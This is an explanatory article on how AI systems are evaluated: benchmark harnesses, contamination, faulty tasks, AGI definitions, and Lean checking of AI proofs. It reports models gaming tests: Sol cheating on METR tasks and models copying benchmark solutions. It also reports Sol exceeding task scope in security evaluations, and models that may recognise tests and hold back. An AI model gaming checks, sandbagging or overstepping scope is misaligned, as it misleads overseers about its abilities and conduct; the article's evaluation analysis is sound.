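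For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private environments unlike the public ones. It also checks the gap between a system's public and semi-private scores for signs of contamination. To interpret that gap, an evaluator needs to know which set is harder, and ARC Prize has given conflicting answers. Its paper describes the public set as easier, while its testing policy describes it as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which uses semi-private tasks. The difference could mean that the public set is easier, as the paper describes it, or that the model had trained on the public games.

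Answers can also leak during the test itself. SWE-Bench Pro is a coding benchmark whose tasks come from real software projects. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped it after finding that some models had copied the solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by using problems that nobody has solved. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, presents a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. No answer key existed then, so none could leak. The protection will weaken as people publish solutions and developers train new models on them.

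### Why Astra has two scores

Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics. Staff looked through its games and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

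OpenAI switched to the settings it uses in its own products, which keep the model's private reasoning and summarise long histories. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

In September, ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gave the model only its own notes, while the Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's memory features. The table shows the results on the semi-private set, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

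| Effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two best-known scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness, which is still a large gap. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored far higher in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at any effort setting in the Standard one.

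Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with reasoning effort set to none than with it set to low. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. One possible explanation is that a model with its hidden reasoning switched off does more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

ARC Prize compares models by their Standard scores because the Standard harness prevents any model from gaining an advantage from software its developer built around it. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's Standard score is 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's.

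ARC Prize also wants to avoid giving a model credit for the ingenuity of the people who built its harness. A harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment, but on another environment the model scored 0.0% with or without it. To show how much a harness can raise a score, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on every public environment by replaying the moves of human players.

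OpenAI argues that evaluators should test a system with the settings that its users get. Any developer who uses OpenAI's models can switch on its memory features, which weren't built for ARC-AGI-3 and are very different from a replay of human moves. An evaluator who leaves these features out may underestimate what people can already do with the system.

The Standard score is better for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players don't forget their plan after every move. ARC Prize itself used the Provider Adapter harness to compare Astra's efficiency with that of human players.

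A harness can also give a model too much help for a fair comparison with people. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra built separate tools to find routes, plan fights and predict patrols. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

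### The budget and the number of runs

A system with more time or money can try more approaches, so a score should be reported with the budget used to achieve it. ARC Prize ends a level once a system has used five times the human median number of actions. The system loses little credit, because finishing at that point would earn only 4%. The limit doesn't restrict how long a model can reason between actions.

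Epoch AI limits how much a model can think. In FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics, a model may use up to a million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) on each problem, and it has to submit an answer after 660,000. A model that would need two million tokens to find the answer gets no credit, the same as a model that would never find it.

ARC Prize's testing policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than that. ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices, so these may not be the amounts it paid. Still, if the foundation waives the cap for some models and not others, it is no longer comparing them under the same conditions.

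The policy also specifies a single run, so some of the difference between two scores is luck. Astra's Provider Adapter scores for the five effort settings from low to maximum are within two points of each other and don't consistently rise or fall with effort. These scores don't show that Astra plays better at high effort than at maximum effort.

Choosing the best of several runs biases the score upward because it favors lucky runs. If a system's scores have a standard deviation of three points, the best of five runs will on average be about 3.5 points higher than a typical run. Live Science reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, use "benchmaxxing" to mean repeating an evaluation under slightly different conditions to find the highest score.

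The draft of OpenAI's announcement that journalists received before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published version gave 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort, respectively, so OpenAI seems to have replaced one genuine result with a slightly better one. The difference is trivial here, but choosing the better result could decide which of two closely matched models ranks first.

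### Faulty tasks

A system can also lose points for a correct answer if the test itself contains errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review was flagging fatal errors in about a third of them. The total grew by the time people had finished checking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a major update in June that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

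If each of these errors had caused Epoch to mark a correct answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version. The real effect was probably smaller, because some errors may not have changed the answer. But anyone who took a score of 50% to mean that a model couldn't solve half the problems would have underestimated the model.

Errors in a benchmark distort scores most when the benchmark is small. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and removed seven, leaving two public problems and 41 private ones. Each private problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, so one wrong answer in the key can reverse the order of two leading models.

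SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, shows how hard it is to find such faults in advance. In each task, a system must fix a real problem in a piece of software, and automatic tests check the fix. Human reviewers had already screened the tasks to weed out bad ones. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they flagged.

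The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The tests for 35.5% of the tasks were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution, so other working solutions failed.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose to examine, which a strong model often failed and which were therefore the most likely to be faulty. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full set of 500 was faulty. If none of those 82 was solvable, a system could legitimately score at most about 84%. A higher score would then be suspicious, because the easiest way to pass a test that accepts only one unstated solution is to have seen that solution before. OpenAI also concluded that the benchmark was contaminated.

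OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports a second audit and estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

These audits came after developers had quoted the scores for months or years. Benchmarks need repeated checks, ideally by people who can see both the tasks and the systems' answers. A task that every strong system "fails" with the same answer is a good place to look for errors in the benchmark. ARC Prize lets outsiders do some of this checking by publishing its testing code and replays of the models' games. A panel of three academics also reviews its methods and policy, but not individual results.

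### Whether the test measures the right ability

A test with perfect tasks and honest scoring can still measure the wrong thing. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts looked for this problem in 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and natural language processing. They examined how each benchmark's paper defined the ability being tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

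About half of the benchmarks claimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining it clearly. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, meaning the researchers used tasks that were easy to obtain. For example, questions borrowed from an exam that people take without a calculator will use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score won't show how well a model handles harder numbers. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

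These counts show how often researchers leave out evidence that a benchmark is valid. A test with a vague definition may still contain good tasks, so the counts don't show that half of all benchmarks are useless. But they do mean that an evaluator can't assume a "reasoning test" measures reasoning just because it appeared at a respected conference.

A similar dispute concerns ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize designed to test reasoning rather than perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the results. This is plausible because human players see a picture, while models receive each frame as text. People easily spot a square in a coloured image, but finding it in 4,096 written values may be hard even for a system that plans well.

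ARC Prize replies that Opus 4.6 couldn't have reached 97.1% on that one environment if it had been unable to perceive the frames. However, the Duke harness let the model run programs on its record of the game, which may have helped it read the grid. A better experiment would give the same models the same games in several formats, with no other help. If their scores varied greatly between formats, the low scores would be weak evidence of poor reasoning.

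Astra has nearly *saturated* ARC-AGI-3, meaning its score has almost no room left to improve. ARC Prize cautions that this isn't proof of AGI. The test's environments have fixed rules and definite goals, but a person starting a business has to decide what is worth doing, and the rules may change before they finish.

How ARC Prize chooses its tests also supports this caution. It looks for tasks that people can do and current AI systems can't, and builds a new benchmark once systems catch up. A system that succeeds on ARC-AGI-3 would close one known gap between people and machines, but there may be others that nobody has built a test for yet.

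### Systems that recognise a test

Tests often look different from ordinary use. The instructions are unusually tidy, the companies and people are fictional, or the task resembles published benchmarks. A system trained on large amounts of text about AI testing may recognize these signs and behave differently. If training rewarded cautious answers in situations that looked like tests, for example, the system may have learned to be more cautious in them, without having anything like a human motive.

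A model can recognise a test even when nobody tells it which test it is taking. ARC Prize doesn't tell people or models that they are taking an ARC test, but Gemini 3 still used the right colours, which shows that a model can connect an unlabelled puzzle with ARC material.

Whether a system recognises that it is being tested matters most for a negative result, where the system doesn't do what the evaluator was looking for. If a system fails to break into a practice computer network, it may lack the skill, or it may have held back because the exercise looked like a test of dangerous abilities. Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. According to OpenAI, Astra never exceeded the scope of its task in security evaluations, while Sol did so in almost half of the test cases. That would be a great improvement if Astra behaves the same way in ordinary use, but if it recognised the evaluations,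 they are much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

A positive result is harder to dismiss than a negative one. A system that breaks into the network has shown that it can, whether it treated the exercise as real or as a test, unless it had already seen the solution or found a flaw in the scoring. How often it would do so in ordinary use remains uncertain. It may have tried harder because the task looked like a test, or attacked the network only because the target was obviously fake.

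An AI system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators can reduce this problem by building tests from real work and comparing the results with records of ordinary use. They can also run the same task twice, once with the usual signs of a test and once without. A large difference in the results would show that the system responds to those signs. If there is no difference, the system may still have recognised both versions as tests, so evaluators also need other kinds of evidence.

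## Has any system met a definition of general intelligence?

Some systems have met an undemanding definition of AGI. The first large language models, for instance, were already general by Blaise Agüera y Arcas's standard. But nobody has shown that a system meets the most widely quoted definition, the one in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Showing this would require evidence about jobs, and each phrase of the definition would have to be measured differently.

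### What OpenAI's definition requires

An evaluator would need a list of all work. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database, which describes what people do in each occupation, is a sensible starting point, but it covers only paid jobs in the United States. The charter doesn't limit the definition to office work, so the list would have to include the work of nurses and plumbers as well as accountants.

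To decide whether a system can do "most" of this work, the evaluator also has to choose how to weight different jobs. Suppose an economy consists of 60 care workers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 analysts who earn $90,000. A system that outperforms the analysts but can't do care work can do the jobs of 40% of the workers, who earn two-thirds of the wages. It meets the definition if the evaluator weights jobs by pay, but not if every worker counts equally.

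Pay also changes. If the system lowers the price of a year of analysis to $10,000, the analysts' share of the total falls to 18%, and the same system no longer qualifies. An evaluator could avoid this by using prices from before the system came out. But the choice of weights would still be a value judgement, as Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and she asks why it should define general intelligence at all.

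Testing whether a system can "outperform humans" requires comparing it with people who do the job for a living. The phrase also doesn't specify whether the system's work has to be better, or whether being faster or cheaper is enough. If a consultant's report were slightly better than the system's but cost a hundred times as much, many clients would buy the system's.

A system is "highly autonomous" if it works with little human help. If a person breaks the job into steps, collects the files and catches the mistakes, the result is partly that person's work. An evaluator could count these interventions, or find the longest job the system can finish alone.

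Three existing tests each cover part of the definition.

### GDPval: single office tasks

OpenAI's own test, GDPval, comes closest to the charter's wording. Briefly's *OpenAI tested GPT-5, Claude, and Gemini on real-world tasks* reports that it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly office jobs, in nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. The occupations include lawyer, software engineer, pharmacist, detective and social worker. According to Dataconomy, the model receives reference files and must produce finished work, such as slides or a formatted document. Experts then compare the result with a human professional's work, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

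OpenAI announced the first results in September 2025, based on 220 of the tasks. According to CoinGeek, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47% of the comparisons, while GPT-5 scored 38.8%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released about 15 months earlier, scored 13.7%. In later results the top model reached roughly 74%, above the 50% that OpenAI treats as parity with the experts.

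That is fast progress, and the blind comparison with professionals is a strength. But the charter's definition requires outperforming humans, so the share of outright wins matters more than the headline figure, which includes ties. The 220 tasks also cover 44 occupations, or about five each, which is too few for an evaluator to conclude that a model outperforms pharmacists, for example.

GDPval also tests autonomy only weakly. Somebody has already decided what needs doing, written the request and attached the right files. Much of a real job is working out what to do and what information is needed, often by asking colleagues who are unsure themselves. OpenAI acknowledged this at the time and said it planned tests of more interactive work.

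GPT-6 Astra's launch page contains dozens of scores but none for GDPval. Tech Trenches, a programmer's blog, calls this the omission worth asking about, but concedes that a high score wouldn't have proved AGI and that a missing one doesn't disprove it. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA v2, the testing firm Artificial Analysis's own version of the test. This is surprising because OpenAI presents Astra as a leap in professional work. However, the ranking only compares models with one another, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether Astra outperforms people.

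### The Remote Labor Index: whole projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on larger pieces of work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept what it produces. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

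This result came a month after Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47% on GDPval. The tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the length of the work probably explains part of the gap. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete only about 12% of 20-step projects if a single error ruins the result. For example, a client won't pay for an animated advert in which the product changes shape halfway through, however good the rest is.

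The 2.5% figure is useful mainly as evidence that scores on short, well-prepared tasks can greatly overstate how much of a job a system can take over. It is an unreliable estimate of what Astra could do, because it predates Astra by almost a year and GDPval scores rose quickly.

### METR's time horizon: longer and longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has a measure that comes closer to autonomy. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer:

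success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

- t is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time.
- k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon refers to human time, so a model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person an hour. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour.

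By 2026, METR's set had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, lies beyond them and METR has to extrapolate. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks. If it also completes 50% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is 16 hours. At 60%, the formula gives 30 hours, and at 75% it gives 256 hours. A few results on long tasks can therefore change the estimated horizon greatly.

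When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the work. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheated attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. An intermediate treatment gave 71 hours. METR did not call any of the three figures robust.

For the charter's definition, 11.3 hours seems the fairest of the three, because an employer would count faked work as a failure. But it may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it hadn't found the shortcut. Excluding the cheated attempts would overstate a model's ability if it cheats mostly on the tasks it finds hardest.

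Even a reliable horizon would need careful interpretation, because succeeding half the time is a low standard for an employee. A model's horizon at a higher standard can be far shorter. In the example above, the model with a 16-hour horizon would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of less than three hours. Skill at software tasks is also weak evidence that a model can do other work in the economy.

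### Brockman's case for the "AGI era"

When Greg Brockman launched Astra, he didn't argue that it met the charter's definition. He gave his fullest explanation in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted shortly before the announcement. He said that OpenAI's founders once expected a moment when everybody would agree that AGI had arrived, but that this hasn't happened because people have their own definitions and the idea has become blurry.

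Brockman's own test is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, and he considers how it does so a detail. Critics often object that a language model stops learning when its training ends. He replies that a model can write notes to itself and read them later, and that this simple method has worked much better than anybody expected.

Brockman has a point, since nobody would deny that a new colleague who remembered everything important by keeping a notebook had learned. The framework of Burnell and colleagues also assesses what a system can do rather than how it does it. But notes store facts better than skills. A trainee can write down where the invoices are more easily than how to tell that a client is about to cancel. An evaluator could test his claim by having Astra do the same job for several weeks, with its notes, and comparing its improvement with a new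 employee's.

Brockman's second reason is computer use, which may be the strongest part of his case. Until recently, an AI system could operate a program only if somebody had built a connector for it, and a lot of software can't support one. A system that reads the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard can in principle operate any software a person can. Brockman calls this almost a universal connector and says OpenAI had the idea in 2015. Because so much office work happens on a screen, a system that can use any program has access to a large share of the economy at once.

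A system with access to a computer may still be unable to use it reliably. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows that run across several applications, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol scored 18.1%. These are large improvements, but Astra still can't complete much of the work reliably.

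He also says that OpenAI's staff spent much of the year writing instructions for how its models should do things in the company, and that several of these now make Astra perform worse because it finds better methods by itself. This would be good evidence of flexibility, and an outsider could check it by running the same tasks with and without the instructions.

On autonomy his account is more mixed. With a month left before a deadline for their new chip, Jalapeño, OpenAI's engineers let a model keep optimising the design without reading its changes, because automatic checks could confirm that the design was still correct. When they read the changes afterwards, they found improvements from their own list that they would never have got round to making. But he also describes software engineers as turning into managers who supply the vision, judgement and feedback. The system isn't "highly autonomous"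 in the charter's sense if it needs them to do this, though it might be if people do it only because they want to stay in charge.

Brockman hedged on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. He told Stratechery that OpenAI would cross most people's threshold for AGI somewhere between the model before Astra and the one after it. At the launch briefing he went further and said he personally thought "we're there". But he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently described AGI in nearly the same words, adding that it was "sort of" here.

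Brockman has a serious argument that Astra is more general than earlier models, but he doesn't have a measurement showing that it has met a definition of general intelligence, and he mostly doesn't claim to have one.

### Huang's case

Jensen Huang's post made a more definite claim with less support. The Free Press Journal reports that he pointed to the progress of OpenAI's models over the past four years and to the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems that OpenAI had used to train Astra. Fast progress doesn't show that a model has reached any particular level of ability. The amount of hardware is even weaker evidence, because it measures the resources used in training rather than the model's abilities.

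Huang's argument in March, that an AI could already build a billion-dollar business, was better because it used a pass mark that outsiders could check. Lex Fridman had proposed that test, and Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). But it would be a poor test of generality, because a lucky product might reach a billion dollars without its maker being able to do much else, and most people would fail it.

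On an earnings call in August, Huang also called the AGI milestone senseless, said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, and argued that AI is already doing productive and profitable work, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. This is a sensible attitude for a business, since a hospital that wants help with billing needs to know whether the system can do billing. But "AGI for certain tasks" lacks the generality that distinguishes AGI from a program that only does billing well. Huang also has a financial interest in the argument, because it encourages people to buy the chips his company sells.

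### What the sceptics reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, responded to Huang within hours. The technology advisory firm Forrester quotes Marcus as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". This criticism is accurate for the post but a bit harsh on Huang's earlier remarks.

Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written before Astra, argues that high scores across many tasks aren't enough, because general intelligence also has to be flexible and reliable in the real world. It cites evidence that only a minority of companies get meaningful returns from AI. But companies can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so low returns may reflect slow adoption instead of limited ability. They are evidence against the claim that AI already does most valuable work, but much weaker evidence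 against the claim that it could.

Johnson doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. This is a strong objection to claims that AGI has arrived, but without a definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either.

### Ten tasks and a bar of eight

Marcus set out his own standard in December 2024, in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expects fast progress. They listed ten tasks and agreed that if AI succeeded at eight by the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence of generality. Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if AI falls short, and Marcus gives $2,000 if it succeeds. They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most capable people can do. The three groups apparently follow the order of the list.

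| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow the plot and jokes of a new film; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| Most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

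The rules exclude ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring, within a budget of roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks per task. A panel that both sides accept decides the outcome and can take months to do so. For the proofs, a system has to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

The bar is very high, however. A system that manages all six of the easier tasks still needs two of the last four, so almost every human would fail. Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and that Marcus turned to them after helping to write another definition of AGI, the ten-domain framework of Hendrycks and colleagues. The bet is older than that framework, so Marcus didn't invent a harder test once AI improved, but he did choose the harder of his two standards. Passing eight tasks would be strong evidence of general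 intelligence, but a system that fell short might still match an ordinary adult.

A forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, reports that Marcus wrote after Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. An unsigned summary, 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, reports that he said Astra meets one or two of ten criteria. Neither statement is a ruling by the judges, and Marcus is a party to the bet.

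Some results are relevant to the tasks. Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that it can learn new video games, but the ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based puzzles on a small grid, and "almost any" game includes fast three-dimensional ones. OpenAI says Astra also formalised the Navier–Stokes solution, but that is one proof and the task calls for twenty. The biographies and legal briefs depend on not making things up. OpenAI's internal test found that Astra's rate of false statements was 4.2%, while Live Science reports a rate of 51% from Artificial Analysis. The two tests presumably measure different things, and neither rate is low enough to show that Astra can do these tasks.

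### Which tests has Astra passed?

A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, and noted that none is generally accepted. Some of the older tests are closer to daily life than any benchmark. In Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, which is close to OpenAI's definition, measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do.

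The society found evidence about Astra on several dimensions of general intelligence, but none on others. For Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, it lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. The society doesn't credit Astra with another model's Navier–Stokes solution, and it should apply the same caution to these results, although a newer model usually keeps most of its predecessor's conversational skill.

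Forrester, by contrast, says AGI is here but "barely competent". Its criteria are self-learning, collaboration and the ability to build tools. It published them in August 2025, so it can't have fitted them to Astra. Forrester thinks Astra only just meets two of the three, because what Astra learns in one session disappears afterwards and it can't build up shared understanding as a colleague does.

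Forrester's lowest stage requires only effective work in a specific domain under close supervision, which is neither the generality nor the autonomy in OpenAI's definition. Forrester's evidence for tool-building also seems to come from ARC Prize's PRO-LONG runs, in which the harness let Astra write and run programs.

| Standard | Evidence about Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 | Fewer actions than the typical human solver on 96% of levels | Passed, but ARC Prize doesn't count this as AGI |
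| Forrester's "competent" AGI | Forrester's own assessment | Passed, according to the firm that wrote the criteria |
| Turing's imitation game | AGI Society lists only earlier GPT models | No result for Astra itself |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | No ruling from the judges | Open until the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI's charter | No GDPval score at launch | No test covers the whole definition |

The table contains no failures, mainly because few of these standards have both a pass mark and a completed test. The clearest failure is that of an older model, GPT-5, which scored 57 of the 100 points that Hendrycks and colleagues require. Outsiders also cannot simply test Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI abandoned its planned release over safety concerns.

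Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, suggests an easier way to look for failures. He told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He didn't name one, but anyone with access to Astra can search for one. A failure would count only if it recurred when other people repeated the task and the evaluator confirmed that eight-year-olds can do the task under the same conditions.

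## How do experts check a mathematical proof found by AI?

Experts can check a mathematical proof far more conclusively than a claim of general intelligence, because each step either follows from what came before or it doesn't. Referees traditionally do this by reading the proof, which can take months even when it is short. Many AI proofs are too long to check this way. OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, fills 1,147 pages. Mathematicians therefore let a computer check the logic, as they did with the Riemann proof, and concentrate on what it can't check.

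### What Lean checks

To check a proof by computer, someone first has to *formalise* it, which means rewriting it in a language such as Lean. Suppose the claim is that the sum of two even numbers is even. On paper, 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) is enough, but in Lean the author also has to declare that a and b are whole numbers and give the rule for taking out the 2. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) or from earlier theorems. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains many theorems that authors can reuse.

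The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. It will reject every wrong step, however many an AI model tries. But the kernel itself might have a bug, and Lean has had bugs in the past. Hindustan Times explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

Formalisation used to be very slow. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project to formalise the prime number theorem, which concerns how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend volunteered to fill in one piece at a time. GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, thinks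 people overlooked how remarkable it was that OpenAI could post the formal proof with the written one.

An evaluator can now reasonably ask for a formal proof of any major AI result in mathematics. Developers don't always supply one. news.at's *Mathematik und KI* reports that Lean has checked only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October collection of manuscripts.

### Gaps, extra axioms and the wrong theorem

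Lean code that runs without errors may still prove less than it seems to. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post by noze, lists several ways this can happen. For example, an author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will provisionally accept the step so that work on the rest can continue. Everything that depends on that step is then unproved.

An author can also add an axiom. In the crudest case, they could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. A subtler shortcut is to hand part of a calculation to Lean's compiler, which is a much larger program than the kernel and so has more room for bugs.

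All of this is easy to detect, because a single command lists every axiom behind a theorem. Mathlib relies on three standard axioms. If the list for a new proof contains anything else, the expert has to find out why.

Checking that the formal statement matches the real problem is harder. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed, and some versions allow an outside force, which must also be smooth. If the person writing the Lean statement forgot that condition, an AI system could "solve" the problem by applying an infinitely strong force. Lean would accept the proof because it would be a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. In Mathlib, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, so a formula that looks right on paper may mean something unexpected where its denominator is zero.

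A statement is usually short even when its proof is enormous. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes how the primes are distributed. The hypothesis is that every number s at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib's version takes only a few lines. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formal statement well over a year before Alpöge announced his proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit him.

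### A wrong proof that became a right one

Even if the formal statement is right and the code has no gaps, the written proof may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a theorem that a school student could check:

If p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 and x ≥ −1, then p(x) ≥ 0.

They wrote a faulty proof in which p(x) is factorised as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and both factors are said to be at least zero. But at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, while this product equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Neither (x − 1)² nor x + 1 is negative when x ≥ −1, so the theorem is true.

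Then they gave the faulty proof to Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean. Astra produced code with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the code, but this did not confirm the written proof.

In another example, the written proof was correct, but Astra replaced it with a different correct proof that skipped one of the steps.

Bastounis and colleagues explain that this happens because the AI system has a fixed statement to prove and revises its code until Lean accepts the code. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the code still follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

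A faithful translation has to match every definition, intermediate result and step. Bastounis and colleagues argue that this is extremely difficult in general, even harder than the halting problem, because a translator has to resolve every ambiguity in the text. Their claim is about all possible mathematical texts, so a mathematician can still compare one paper with its code. Bastounis and colleagues did this themselves, but found the work slow and delicate.

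An AI system could also translate the Lean code back into English, but somebody would then have to check that translation as well.

### Navier–Stokes: the code and the paper differ

The official Navier–Stokes problem consists of four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. According to statements A and B, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly, with no outside force acting on it, will keep moving smoothly forever. According to C and D, there is some smooth starting motion and smooth outside force for which the fluid will not keep moving smoothly forever. A and C are about a fluid that fills infinite space, while B and D are about one whose motion repeats at regular distances in every direction.

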